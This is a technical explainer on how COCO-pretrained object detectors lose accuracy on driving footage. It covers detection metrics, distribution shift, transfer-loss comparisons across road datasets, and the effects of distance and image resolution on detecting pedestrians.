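# How well pretrained object detectors work on live road footage, and how to measure the gap from their benchmark scores

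## What does a detector's benchmark score measure?

An object detector is a program that locates and names the objects in an image. Many carmakers, traffic engineers and robot builders start from a detector that somebody else has trained. These pretrained detectors are usually trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photos in which people have outlined and named the objects. The developers publish the detector's weights (the numbers the network learned in training) with a score out of 100. Recent detectors score roughly between 40 and 66.

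A detector's benchmark score measures how well its boxes match the labels on a fixed set of 5,000 photos. Anyone planning to run the detector on video from a moving vehicle needs to know how the score is calculated and what it doesn't measure.

### Boxes, classes and confidence

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a bounding box (an upright rectangle), a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence ranks the detector's predictions. It isn't necessarily a probability, so boxes with a confidence of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

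Many detectors first produce several overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every less confident box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the most confident box left. Bernotas (2026) points out in *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection* that NMS can also remove useful predictions. Two pedestrians walking side by side may overlap so much in the image that NMS deletes the box for one of them. Some newer designs, such as RT-DETR, learn to give one box per object and don't use NMS.

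To decide whether a box is close enough to the truth, scoring programs use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The same position error lowers IoU much more for small objects than for large ones. If a predicted box is the same size as a labelled box of 200 by 200 pixels but sits 4 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.96. For a box of 20 by 20 pixels, the same 4-pixel error lowers the IoU to 0.67.

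### Average precision, worked by hand

A prediction is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and its IoU with a labelled object reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.50. Any other prediction is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object without a matching prediction is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Scoring programs such as MMDetection's *cocoeval mp* match predictions to labelled objects in order of confidence, starting with the highest. Each labelled object can match only one prediction, so a second box on the same car is a false positive.

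Suppose a road image contains four labelled cars, A to D, and a detector returns five "car" boxes.

| Rank | Confidence | Best IoU with a labelled car | Result at IoU 0.50 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 (car A) | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 (car B) | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 (a skip by the kerb) | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
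| 4 | 0.55 | 0.62 (car C) | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.31 (car D) | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The fifth box is in roughly the right place but too far off to match car D, so it adds a false positive, and car D still counts as a miss.

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The usual convention smooths the curve by giving each recall level the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that it is 0, since no prediction ever finds car D:

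AP = (0.50 × 1.00) + (0.25 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.6875

The exact AP depends on how the program calculates it from the curve. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) distinguishes two variants of AP that give different results only because they read the curve differently. COCO's program samples the curve at 101 evenly spaced recall levels, which gives 0.691 instead of 0.6875.

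COCO then repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the example, the AP stays at 0.6875 from 0.50 to 0.60. From 0.65 to 0.80, the box on car C no longer counts as a match, and the AP is 0.50. At 0.85 and 0.90, only the box on car A still counts, and the AP is 0.25. At 0.95, no box matches and the AP is 0. The average of the ten values is 0.456, or 45.6 on the scale of 100. The detector finds three of the four cars with one false alarm, and its score is this low mainly because its boxes are a little loose.

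Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores over all classes. Researchers often call it "AP" too. Every class has the same weight, however rare or irrelevant to traffic. Six of COCO's 80 classes are road users (person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus and truck), and together they account for 7.5 percent of the weight in mAP. If a detector's score for cars dropped by 10 points and nothing else changed, its mAP would drop by about 0.1 points.

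AP also uses confidence scores only to rank predictions. Halving every confidence in the table would leave the AP unchanged, but a vehicle that acts on boxes above 0.5 would then receive none. That cut-off, called the operating point, has to be chosen separately from mAP.

### What is in COCO

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted photos of objects in ordinary, cluttered scenes. They expected detectors to do badly on these but well on the top results of a web search, which for "bike" show a bicycle in profile, in the middle of the frame, with nothing in front of it. So they searched Flickr, a site where amateur photographers share their work, for pairs of objects such as "dog + car". This turned up busier scenes, often with many other objects in them. They kept at most five photos that the same photographer had taken within a short time.

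The collection contains 328,000 images, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects per image, compared with fewer than three in PASCAL VOC, the older benchmark. Lin and colleagues planned 91 classes and released 80. The eleven they left out include street signs, which they found ambiguous and hard to label. When an image had many objects of one class, paid workers outlined the first 10 to 15 and marked the rest as a single "crowd" region. Scoring ignores these regions, so missing the pedestrians inside one on a packed pavement doesn't lower a detector's score.

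Current papers normally use the 2017 division of COCO's photos, which *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) gives as 118,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. *GRAIN* (2026) notes that standard scoring counts at most 100 boxes per image. Standard scoring also gives separate results for small, medium and large objects. An object is small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels (1,024 in all), medium up to 96 × 96 (9,216) and large above that. About 41 percent of COCO's labelled objects are small. COCO counts the pixels inside an object's outline, while Bernotas applies the same limits to the area of its box. The box is never smaller than the outline, so a cyclist or a person with outstretched arms can fall into a larger size band under Bernotas's method.

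COCO's labels are incomplete. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had the 5,000 validation photos relabelled, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose 40 percent, from 36,781 to 51,487, and most of the additions were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. All six detectors they tested scored lower on the new labels than on the originals, by 0.1 to 5.2 points. Two pairs of neighbouring detectors swapped places, but the ranking otherwise stayed the same. COCO scores therefore seem more reliable for ranking detectors on COCO photos than for measuring how much a detector finds.

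### Where the leading scores stand in 2026

Detectors fast enough for video now reach about 60 mAP. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists models from 40.9 mAP at 1.7 milliseconds per image to 57.5 at 11.8 milliseconds. *GTR* (2026) reports 53.6 to 59.4 across four model sizes with preliminary training on Objects365, another large photo collection, and 50.7 to 56.2 without it. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, had already reached 60.1 with their largest model at 17.2 milliseconds, and believe it is the first real-time detector above 60. That model scores much lower on small objects (43.2) than on medium (64.9) or large ones (76.2).

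Much larger networks score higher. In *DINOv3* (2025), a detector built on a seven-billion-parameter network scores about 66, only 0.2 points above a rival in the same comparison. The paper calls performance on COCO "mostly saturated".

Differences of a point or two between published scores may mean very little. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) warns that a comparison is interpretable only if the images and settings are identical, and Robinson and colleagues show how much settings can matter. They re-measured the medium-size YOLOv11 and obtained a score of 49.7, compared with the published 51.5. They suspect that the published score was computed with a different form of NMS from the one the detector applies in use. When they stored the network's numbers at lower precision, as developers often do for speed, the score fell to 48.3.

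Robinson and colleagues also worry about the common practice of trying many settings, keeping whichever does best on the 5,000 validation photos, and then reporting the score on those same photos. They give the example of D-FINE, which its developers tuned extensively in this way. The medium-size version leads RT-DETR by 6 points on COCO, but by 1 point on a set of 100 other datasets, with fresh training on each. This is consistent with over-tuning but doesn't prove it, since the lead could also shrink because the other datasets have less room for improvement.

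### Road datasets and distribution shift

Most comparisons with COCO use three collections of road footage. For KITTI (2012), researchers drove a station wagon with cameras on its roof in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight. For Cityscapes (2016), a camera behind the windscreen recorded street scenes in 50 cities, nearly all German, by day and in fair weather. BDD100K consists of 100,000 clips of about 40 seconds each, which ordinary drivers in the United States recorded from their own vehicles by day and night and in varied weather.

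The differences between this kind of footage and COCO are forms of distribution shift, which means that a detector is used on data that differs from its training data. Statisticians describe a dataset by how often each combination of an image, x, and its correct set of boxes and classes, y, occurs. That can change in three ways.

The images may change while the correct answer for any given image stays the same, which is called covariate shift. Footage from a rainy night, with headlights glaring through drops on the windscreen, is unlike most of the detector's training images, but a car in it should still be labelled as a car, with a box around it.

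A change in the mix of objects (label shift) can lower a detector's precision even if the objects themselves look the same. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of pedestrians and reports one false pedestrian every ten frames. On a shopping street with one pedestrian per frame, 100 frames yield 80 correct boxes and 10 false ones, a precision of 89 percent. On a country road with one pedestrian every 20 frames, 100 frames yield 4 correct boxes and 10 false ones. Precision falls to 29 percent, although the detector still finds the same share of pedestrians and makes the same number of false reports per frame.

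Finally, the labels may change meaning (concept shift), so that the same picture has a different correct answer. COCO labels a cyclist as a "person" and a "bicycle", each with its own box, whereas KITTI labels the two together as one "cyclist". Penquitt and colleagues came close to isolating this effect when they relabelled KITTI under rules that count every visible object. An RT-DETR trained on the original labels fell from 78.5 mAP to 27.3 when scored against the new ones.

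Road footage usually brings all three changes at once, and a score on held-out COCO photos does not directly measure how a detector handles any of them. Testing on photos the detector did not train on guards against rewarding memorization. When Lin and colleagues divided the collection, they also removed near-duplicates and kept photos taken by the same photographer on the same date together. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *COCO-O* that deep networks rely on the assumption that training and test data are independent draws from one distribution. That assumption holds almost by construction for COCO's training and validation photos, because both sets come from the same Flickr searches and follow the same labelling rules. A detector's COCO score could therefore be the same whether it is very sensitive to rain on the lens or hardly sensitive at all. Adding more Flickr photos would make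 the score more precise without changing this.

Mao and colleagues measured how far scores can fall when the assumption fails. They gathered 6,782 web images that show objects from COCO's 80 classes in bad weather or as paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector from 2015, scored 37.4 on COCO and averaged 16.4 on the new images. It scored 25.1 on the photos of rain, snow and fog, the only group that resembles footage from a vehicle camera.

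Part of such a drop may come from the new images being harder for any detector, rather than from the shift. Lin and colleagues' first experiments show how to separate the two. A detector of an older design, trained on PASCAL VOC, scored 29.6 there and 16.9 on COCO, a fall of 12.7 points. The same design trained on COCO scored 19.1 on COCO. By that comparison, 10.5 of the 12.7 points came from harder photos and 2.2 from training on a different dataset. However, the COCO version was trained on a small sample of the data, and fuller training might have increased the second figure.

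## How much accuracy does a COCO-trained detector lose on driving images?

COCO-trained detectors usually score lower on road footage than on COCO photos, but the size of the drop varies widely. Three comparisons started from a COCO score of 37.6 and found road scores of 30.6, 20.6 and 13.1, depending mainly on the road dataset. Scores for cars often stay about the same or rise, but in the most direct comparison, scores for people fell by 45 to 72 percent.

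Most of these measurements come from detectors designed between 2015 and 2018, such as Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which score about 20 points below the best real-time detectors of 2026. These designs are outdated as products, but their results are still the best evidence on the size of the loss, because researchers have tested the same design both with COCO training and with road training.

### Cars and people compared

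Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of a COCO-trained RetinaNet on ten labelled datasets to check a method for estimating accuracy without labels (*Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments*). They left the detector unchanged, resized every image to 800 × 1,333 pixels and used at most 5,000 images per dataset.

The detector scored 34.2 for vehicles on COCO, 31.5 on BDD100K, 40.2 on Cityscapes and 41.2 on KITTI. It scored 41.1 on DETRAC, which comes from fixed cameras overlooking roads, and between 25.2 and 32.8 on four smaller collections of traffic images. Taken alone, these vehicle scores could reasonably suggest that COCO training is good enough for the road.

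Yang and colleagues also scored cars and people separately on the datasets that label both:

| Tested on | Car | Change from COCO | Person | Change from COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 34.0 | | 43.1 | |
| Cityscapes | 39.7 | +5.7 | 23.9 | −19.2 |
| KITTI | 43.7 | +9.7 | 11.9 | −31.2 |
| Self-driving (a public collection of driving images) | 31.7 | −2.3 | 14.7 | −28.4 |

On COCO, this detector scores higher for people than for cars, but on all three road datasets it scores much lower for people. Averaging the two classes hides most of this change. On Cityscapes, the score for people drops by almost half, while the mean of the two classes falls only from 38.5 to 31.8.

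The rise for cars is probably because many cars in COCO are background objects, small or partly hidden behind the photographer's subject. A camera on a vehicle often has other cars in plain view.

But a higher score doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy. The 43.7 for cars may still be far below what a KITTI-trained detector can reach. The RT-DETR that Penquitt and colleagues trained on KITTI scored 78.5 mAP on KITTI's original labels, though the two scores aren't directly comparable because RT-DETR is a newer design and its score is an average over all of KITTI's classes. The low score for people on KITTI may also partly reflect the dataset's labels, which have a separate "cyclist" class.

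Yang and colleagues also give scores for a pedestrian detector that was very likely trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of web photos of crowds, rather than on COCO. It scored 33.5 on CrowdHuman, 26.7 on COCO, 19.0 on Cityscapes, 16.8 on EuroCity (street scenes from European cities) and 13.3 on KITTI. CrowdHuman is listed as the training set in the table's caption, and the detector scored highest there by far, but COCO is listed in a figure caption, which makes the scores easy to misquote. They therefore don't measure the loss of a COCO-trained detector. They do suggest that poor pedestrian detection on road images isn't limited to detectors trained on COCO, since one trained on a different set of photos, full of people, also did badly.

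### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Cars and people are only two of the classes that matter on the road. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, covered more of them. They trained four copies of Faster R-CNN with the same recipe, on COCO, Objects365, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and ran each copy on the validation images of all four datasets. When a detector met a dataset other than its own, they scored only the classes that both datasets share. The scores, in mAP, are:

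| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 28.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Objects365 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.6 | 26.8 | 40.2 | 27.5 |
| BDD100K | 13.1 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 29.8 |

The COCO-trained detector scores 20.6 on Cityscapes and 13.1 on BDD100K. These scores follow the labels on the published grid, which has the training data across the top and the test data down the side, as here. However, Chakraborty and colleagues discuss the grid as if the rows were the training data, which would make the scores only 1.5 on Cityscapes and 1.9 on BDD100K.

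Yang and colleagues' results favour the labels on the grid. Cityscapes has eight classes of object, and COCO includes seven of them (all except "rider"). Their COCO-trained RetinaNet scored 39.7 on cars in Cityscapes. If it had scored zero on the other six shared classes, its mean would still have been:

39.7 / 7 = 5.7

That is almost four times the 1.5 in the text. Adding the 23.9 for people raises the minimum to 9.1. The two studies used different detectors, but both are standard designs built on the same image network, ResNet-50, so it's hard to see how one could do so much worse than the other on the same images.

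In *Simple Multi-dataset Detection* (2021), Zhou, Koltun and Krähenbühl scored object outlines instead of boxes and also found that transfer worked better from COCO to Cityscapes than in the other direction. Their COCO-trained model scored 19.6 on Cityscapes, and their Cityscapes-trained model scored 0.0 on COCO. The abstract of the 2026 paper also matches the labels, since it says the worst failures occur when moving from narrow datasets to broad ones, but the paper's conclusion says the opposite. The rest of this section follows the labels.

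Even so, the grid gives only a rough estimate of the loss. Transfer between the two photo collections scores 28.6 in one direction and 4.6 in the other, which is strange under either interpretation. Differences in class names, or in how the scoring program averages over classes, may be affecting some entries. The Cityscapes test also has only 500 images.

The Cityscapes score fits reasonably well with Yang and colleagues' results. A mean of 20.6 over seven classes gives a total of about 144, and subtracting their scores for cars and people leaves about 81 for buses, trucks, trains, motorcycles and bicycles, or 16 each on average. This is only a rough estimate because it combines scores from two detectors, but it suggests that cars are the exception and that most other shared classes score lower than the person class.

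### Separating difficulty from transfer loss

The fall from 37.6 on COCO to 13.1 on BDD100K can be split in the same way as Lin and colleagues' drop from PASCAL VOC to COCO. The standard of comparison is an in-domain detector, which has the same design but trained on the road dataset itself:

Difficulty = COCO score − in-domain detector's score on the road test

Transfer loss = in-domain detector's score on the road test − pretrained detector's score on the road test

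The two add up to the total drop. With Chakraborty and colleagues' scores, they come to:

| Road test | Pretrained detector on COCO | In-domain detector on road test | Pretrained detector on road test | Total drop | Difficulty | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 37.6 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| Cityscapes | 37.6 | 40.2 | 20.6 | 17.0 | −2.6 | 19.6 |

About a third of the drop on BDD100K comes from the test being harder than COCO, since even a detector trained on BDD100K scores only 29.8. The other 16.7 points are transfer loss. A detector trained on Cityscapes scores slightly higher there than a COCO-trained detector scores on COCO, so the part of the Cityscapes drop due to difficulty is negative, and the transfer loss is larger than the total drop.

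The total drop therefore makes BDD100K look like the worse case for a COCO-trained detector, but the transfer loss is greater on Cityscapes. The relative loss is greater on BDD100K, where the COCO-trained detector reaches 44 percent of the in-domain score, compared with 51 percent on Cityscapes. A developer deciding whether to pay for road training would want the transfer loss, which estimates how much that training could add. Someone who has to use the detector as it is would care more about the 13.1 itself.

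The main weakness of this split is that the scores average over different classes. The score of 37.6 covers all 80 COCO classes. The in-domain scores cover the eight Cityscapes classes or the ten BDD100K classes, and the transfer scores cover only the classes shared with COCO.

On Cityscapes, the in-domain score includes riders and the transfer score doesn't, but this probably has a modest effect on the transfer loss. The in-domain detector's mean is 40.2 with riders included. Without them, it would be 43.1 if the detector scored 20 on riders, or 38.8 if it scored 50. The transfer loss would then be between about 18 and 22.5 points.

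The difficulty figure is less reliable because the grid has no COCO score for road users alone. A tester with access to the detectors could fix this with little work by scoring all of them on the same classes and repeating the subtraction.

The measured loss also depends on how good the in-domain detector is. Cityscapes has far fewer training images than COCO, and a detector trained on too few images makes the loss look small. This may have happened with Zhou and colleagues' outline scores, where the Cityscapes-trained model scored 21.5 on Cityscapes, only 1.9 points above the COCO-trained one. Given their box scores, a weak Cityscapes-trained model is a more likely explanation for the small gap than COCO training being nearly sufficient.

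For those box scores they used Cascade R-CNN, a 2018 design, and counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.50. The COCO-trained detector scored 39.6 on Cityscapes, compared with 54.6 for the in-domain detector, a transfer loss of 15.0 points. They repeated the comparison on other kinds of images:

| Test data | COCO-trained | In-domain | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (web photos) | 80.0 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
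| CrowdHuman (web photos of crowds) | 73.9 | 80.0 | 6.1 |
| Cityscapes (road images) | 39.6 | 54.6 | 15.0 |
| VIPER (driving scenes from a video game) | 13.9 | 31.8 | 17.9 |

A COCO-trained detector can thus match an in-domain one on a dataset it wasn't trained on, if the images are web photos like COCO's. The large losses occur on driving scenes. The same detector scored 30.5 on KITTI and 25.9 on WildDash, a collection of difficult road scenes. However, neither dataset has an in-domain score for comparison, and the KITTI test had only 200 images.

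Zhou and colleagues also trained one detector on COCO, Objects365, OpenImages (another large photo collection) and Mapillary (18,000 traffic images). It scored 52.6 on Cityscapes without training on Cityscapes images, 2.0 points below the in-domain detector. A detector trained on Mapillary alone scored 44.7. Most of the transfer loss on Cityscapes therefore seems avoidable without labelled Cityscapes images, if the training data is broad enough and includes traffic.

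### Detectors trained on other roads

Detectors trained on one road dataset can also do poorly on another. *Generative Texture Diversification*, a 2026 paper on synthetic pedestrians, reports pedestrian detection scores for YOLOv7, a detector from 2022, at an IoU threshold of 0.50. On KITTI, a detector trained on KITTI scored 88.0, while one trained on BDD100K scored 64.1. The gap was much larger on BDD100K, where the BDD100K-trained detector scored 67.3 and the KITTI-trained one scored 11.1.

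The grid has the same lopsided pattern. A detector trained on BDD100K scores 27.5 on Cityscapes, but one trained on Cityscapes scores only 2.5 on BDD100K. Detectors seem to transfer much better from a broader dataset to a narrower one than the reverse, and BDD100K, which includes night and bad-weather clips, is the broadest of the three.

On BDD100K, the COCO-trained detector scores higher (13.1) than the Cityscapes-trained one (2.5). Training on road footage from the wrong places and conditions can prepare a detector less well than training on varied holiday and household photos. A team without its own labelled training footage can test both detectors on the same few hundred labelled frames, rather than assume that the one trained on other roads is the safer choice.

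### Road clips labelled by COCO's rules

The comparisons so far use datasets with their own labelling rules, which can lower a detector's score even when its detections are correct. Chakraborty and colleagues found that accepting near-equivalent class names recovered only about 3 points on each road dataset, but the rules cover more than names. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) avoided much of this problem in *Towards Streaming Perception* by labelling road clips to match COCO.

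Argoverse-HD is a test set made from video in Argoverse, a driving dataset recorded in two American cities. It has 24 clips of 15 to 30 seconds, about 15,000 frames in all, with boxes drawn for eight COCO classes: the six road users, traffic lights and stop signs. The labels follow COCO's class definitions and use its "crowd" regions. An unchanged COCO-trained Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also draws outlines, scored 37.6 on COCO and 30.6 on these clips.

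That drop of 7.0 points is much smaller than the 17.0 and 24.5 in the grid. Matching labels may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of cities, weather and classes. Li and colleagues don't say whether the COCO score covers all 80 classes or only the eight. The score rose from 50.3 to 52.4 for large objects, but fell from 41.4 to 33.1 for medium ones and from 20.7 to 12.2 for small ones.

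Argoverse-HD frames are 1,920 pixels wide, while COCO photos are at most 640, and a developer may shrink the frames to save time. *FOVEA* (2021) reports how much this costs a COCO-trained Faster R-CNN, both unchanged and after fine-tuning (further training on images from the new dataset):

| Width of frames given to the detector | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Time per frame, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
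| 1,920 pixels | 32.7 | 33.3 | 134 ms |
| 1,440 pixels | 27.6 | 29.2 | 87 ms |
| 960 pixels | 21.5 | 24.2 | 49 ms |

Halving the input width lowered the unchanged detector's score by 11.2 points, while fine-tuning raised it by between 0.6 and 2.7. Two testers could therefore run the same weights on the same clips and get scores more than 10 points apart because they chose different input sizes. Any report of transfer loss should give the input size, and the in-domain detector should use the same size.

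The small gain from fine-tuning is weak evidence that the transfer loss is small. At the time, Argoverse-HD had no human labels for its training clips, so the researchers fine-tuned on boxes from HTC, a slower and more accurate detector. Li and colleagues had measured an off-the-shelf HTC at 38.0 on the test clips. The fine-tuned detector was learning to imitate HTC, including its mistakes, and it trained for only three passes through the data. A detector trained on human-labeled driving images might do considerably better.

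The scores by class again favour large vehicles. At full width, the unchanged detector scored 57.2 on buses, 49.5 on cars, 33.7 on people, 21.1 on motorcycles and 5.7 on bicycles. Fine-tuning raised the bicycle score only to 6.7. With only 24 clips, a few bicycles could dominate that result, but the detector was close to useless for finding bicycles despite an overall score above 30.

### Missed objects and loose boxes

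A drop in mAP can mean that the detector misses more objects, reports more false ones, or draws boxes that fit less well. Li and colleagues' results suggest that poor fit is a substantial part of the loss. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, mAP fell 13 percent, from 59.8 on COCO to 52.3 on the road clips. At the stricter threshold of 0.75, it fell 23 percent, from 40.5 to 31.2.

*Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) reports a similar result for a current detector, the medium-size YOLO26. The boxes that matched a labelled object had a mean IoU of 0.799 with the COCO weights and 0.888 after fine-tuning on simulated scenes and 500 real road images. A box with an IoU of 0.799 passes six of COCO's ten thresholds, and one with 0.888 passes eight. The detector's mAP could therefore differ noticeably even if it found the same objects before and after fine-tuning.

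That test used roadside cameras instead of vehicle-mounted ones, and mean IoU leaves out objects the detector missed. The result therefore shows that a current COCO-trained detector draws looser boxes on traffic than a fine-tuned one, but it doesn't give the full transfer loss. For an application that only needs to detect whether a pedestrian is present, loose boxes matter much less than missed pedestrians, so the score at an IoU threshold of 0.50 is more useful.

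### Newer detectors and off-the-shelf use

*EMT* (Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2025) also shows how large the loss can look at a single confidence threshold. The paper uses about 57 minutes of dashcam video recorded in the United Arab Emirates, by day and night and in dry and rainy weather. It compares an off-the-shelf YOLOX-L, a 2021 design, with the same design fine-tuned on part of the footage. Both models reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.4.

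| Road user | Precision, off the shelf | Precision, fine-tuned | Recall, off the shelf | Recall, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 90.1% | 85.5% | 23.6% | 66.9% |
| Pedestrians | 65.6% | 82.8% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| Motorbikes | 96.2% | 93.1% | 4.6% | 56.7% |
| Cyclists | 50.0% | 93.6% | 0.65% | 95.5% |

The off-the-shelf detector was usually right when it reported a vehicle or a motorbike, but it missed most of them. It found about one in ten labelled pedestrians. A developer watching the video with the boxes drawn on it might think the detector was working well, because there were few false alarms and misses are much harder to spot.

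These figures probably overstate the loss for a typical COCO-trained detector. The weights came from ByteTrack, a program for tracking pedestrians in video, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues don't state what data the detector was trained on. A lower confidence threshold might also have recovered some of the missed objects, though with more false alarms. The cyclist result is based on 154 labelled boxes, of which the off-the-shelf detector found one. A single cyclist in view for about 15 seconds would produce that many boxes at ten labelled frames per second.

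Training on much broader data than COCO does not remove the gap. Grounding DINO, which detects objects that a user names in text, was trained on far more than COCO. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that it scored 34.3 without further training on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of Cityscapes images with simulated fog. A detector with the same image network, adapted from clear to foggy Cityscapes images, scored 52.9. The 18.6-point difference is close to the transfer loss of the older Faster R-CNN on the clear images, but the tests differ too much to show whether newer detectors transfer any better.

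## How do distance, viewpoint and occlusion make road users harder to detect?

A pedestrian 50 metres ahead of a car may be only 34 pixels tall in the camera's image, and 17 after the software shrinks the frame for the detector. COCO-trained detectors do well on buses and nearby cars but badly on people and bicycles, in large part because people and bicycles appear smaller in the image. Parked cars and other pedestrians also often hide part of a person.

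Distance and occlusion still make road users harder to detect even when a detector is trained on road footage. *PAVE* (2025), a dataset from production vehicles, reports that a detector trained on it scores lower on motorcycles and bicycles, mainly because they are often far away or partly hidden.

### From metres to pixels

An object's height in the image depends on its real height, its distance and the camera:

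Height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

The focal length in pixels describes how strongly the lens and sensor magnify the scene. If it is 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide appears 34 pixels tall and 12 pixels wide at 50 metres. Doubling the distance halves the height and width, so the area falls to a quarter. COCO classes objects as "small" if their area is below 1,024 pixels. The adult's box falls below that limit at about 32 metres, and the box of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, seen from behind, does so at about 51 metres.

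Camera makers usually give the focal length in millimetres, which can be converted to pixels by multiplying by the image height in pixels and dividing by the sensor height in millimetres. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, did this calculation for thermal cameras on the roof of a car near Grenoble. With a 14-millimetre lens, an 8.16-millimetre sensor and an image 480 pixels high, an adult at 50 metres is 28.8 pixels tall and a child one metre tall is 16.5. More than 35 percent of the people labelled in their test images were 29 pixels tall or less.

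*GRAIN* points out that detection depends on an object's size after the image is resized. Many real-time detectors take images 640 pixels wide. COCO photos are no wider than that, so they don't need to shrink, but a road frame 1,280 pixels wide must be halved in width and height. The adult at 50 metres then measures 17 by 6 pixels, and adults count as "small" beyond 16 metres instead of 32.

### Why a few pixels aren't enough

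Detectors shrink the image further as they process it. A typical network summarizes its input on grids whose cells measure 8, 16 or 32 pixels on a side. On the finest grid, the 17-by-6-pixel adult is about two cells tall and less than one cell wide, so every cell that contains part of the person also contains background. On the coarsest grid, the person fills about a tenth of one cell.

Small objects can also contribute less to training. Older detectors such as Mask R-CNN learn by matching labelled objects to anchors, which are preset boxes spread across the image. *Augmentation for small object detection* (2019) found that a large object in COCO matched 2.5 anchors on average, while a small object matched one. The best-matching anchor had a mean IoU of 0.29 for small objects and 0.66 for large ones. Many newer detectors don't use anchors, so these figures don't apply to them directly.

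Finally, the scoring is less forgiving. The table shows the IoU for the same adult if the detector draws a box of the right size but two pixels too far to one side:

| Distance | Box in 1,280-pixel frame | IoU | Box in 640-pixel frame | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 × 60 | 0.94 | 85 × 30 | 0.88 |
| 20 m | 85 × 30 | 0.88 | 43 × 15 | 0.76 |
| 50 m | 34 × 12 | 0.71 | 17 × 6 | 0.50 |
| 100 m | 17 × 6 | 0.50 | 9 × 3 | 0.20 |

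At 10 metres in the full-width frame, the box passes nine of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. In the half-width frame, it passes one at 50 metres and none at 100 metres. Real errors probably shrink somewhat as the object gets smaller, so the table exaggerates the trend.

In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) measured how small an object can get before a detector misses it. They defined size as the square root of the box's area in the image the detector receives. Recall was 75 percent at 14.3 pixels, 50 percent at 8.7 and 25 percent at 5.6. For the adult in the example, recall would fall to 75 percent at about 71 metres in the full-width frame and 35 metres in the half-width one, and to 50 percent at about 116 and 58 metres. These distances are only a rough guide, because Becker and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on drone images.

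### Higher resolution, tiles and zooming in

In the last section, halving the width of Argoverse-HD frames cost an unchanged Faster R-CNN 11.2 points. The scores by size in *FOVEA* show that the loss falls almost entirely on small and medium objects:

| Width of frames given to the detector | Small | Medium | Large | People (all sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels | 14.4 | 35.6 | 51.8 | 33.7 |
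| 960 pixels | 2.8 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 20.8 |

*FOVEA* also reports a test on BDD100K with frames shrunk from 1,280 pixels to 640, as in the example. The overall score fell from 22.6 to 15.1, and the score for small objects fell from 5.7 to 1.0. It isn't clear whether the detector used COCO weights or weights fine-tuned on Argoverse-HD.

A developer with spare computing power can use a larger detector or a larger input image. Becker and colleagues found the larger input more useful on the drone images. The small version of YOLOv10 scored 38.5 with a 2,048-pixel input, while the medium version scored 36.8 with a 1,280-pixel input and used slightly more computation.

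A common alternative is tiling, which means cutting the image into overlapping pieces, running the detector on each one and merging the boxes. With the small YOLOv10, the best-known tiling tool, SAHI, scored 31.5, below the 33.7 from a single pass over the whole image at 1,280 pixels. Adding tiles to the 1,280-pixel pass raised its score to 35.0, still below the 38.5 from a single pass at 2,048 pixels. Tiling also takes longer. The 2,048-pixel pass took 9.6 milliseconds alone and about 51 with tiles added, which is too slow for video at 30 frames per second.

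Tiling clearly improved accuracy on aerial images several thousand pixels wide, but few vehicle cameras produce frames that large. Tiling also cuts through objects at tile borders, and *GRAIN* warns that a detector often gives such a fragment its own high-confidence box.

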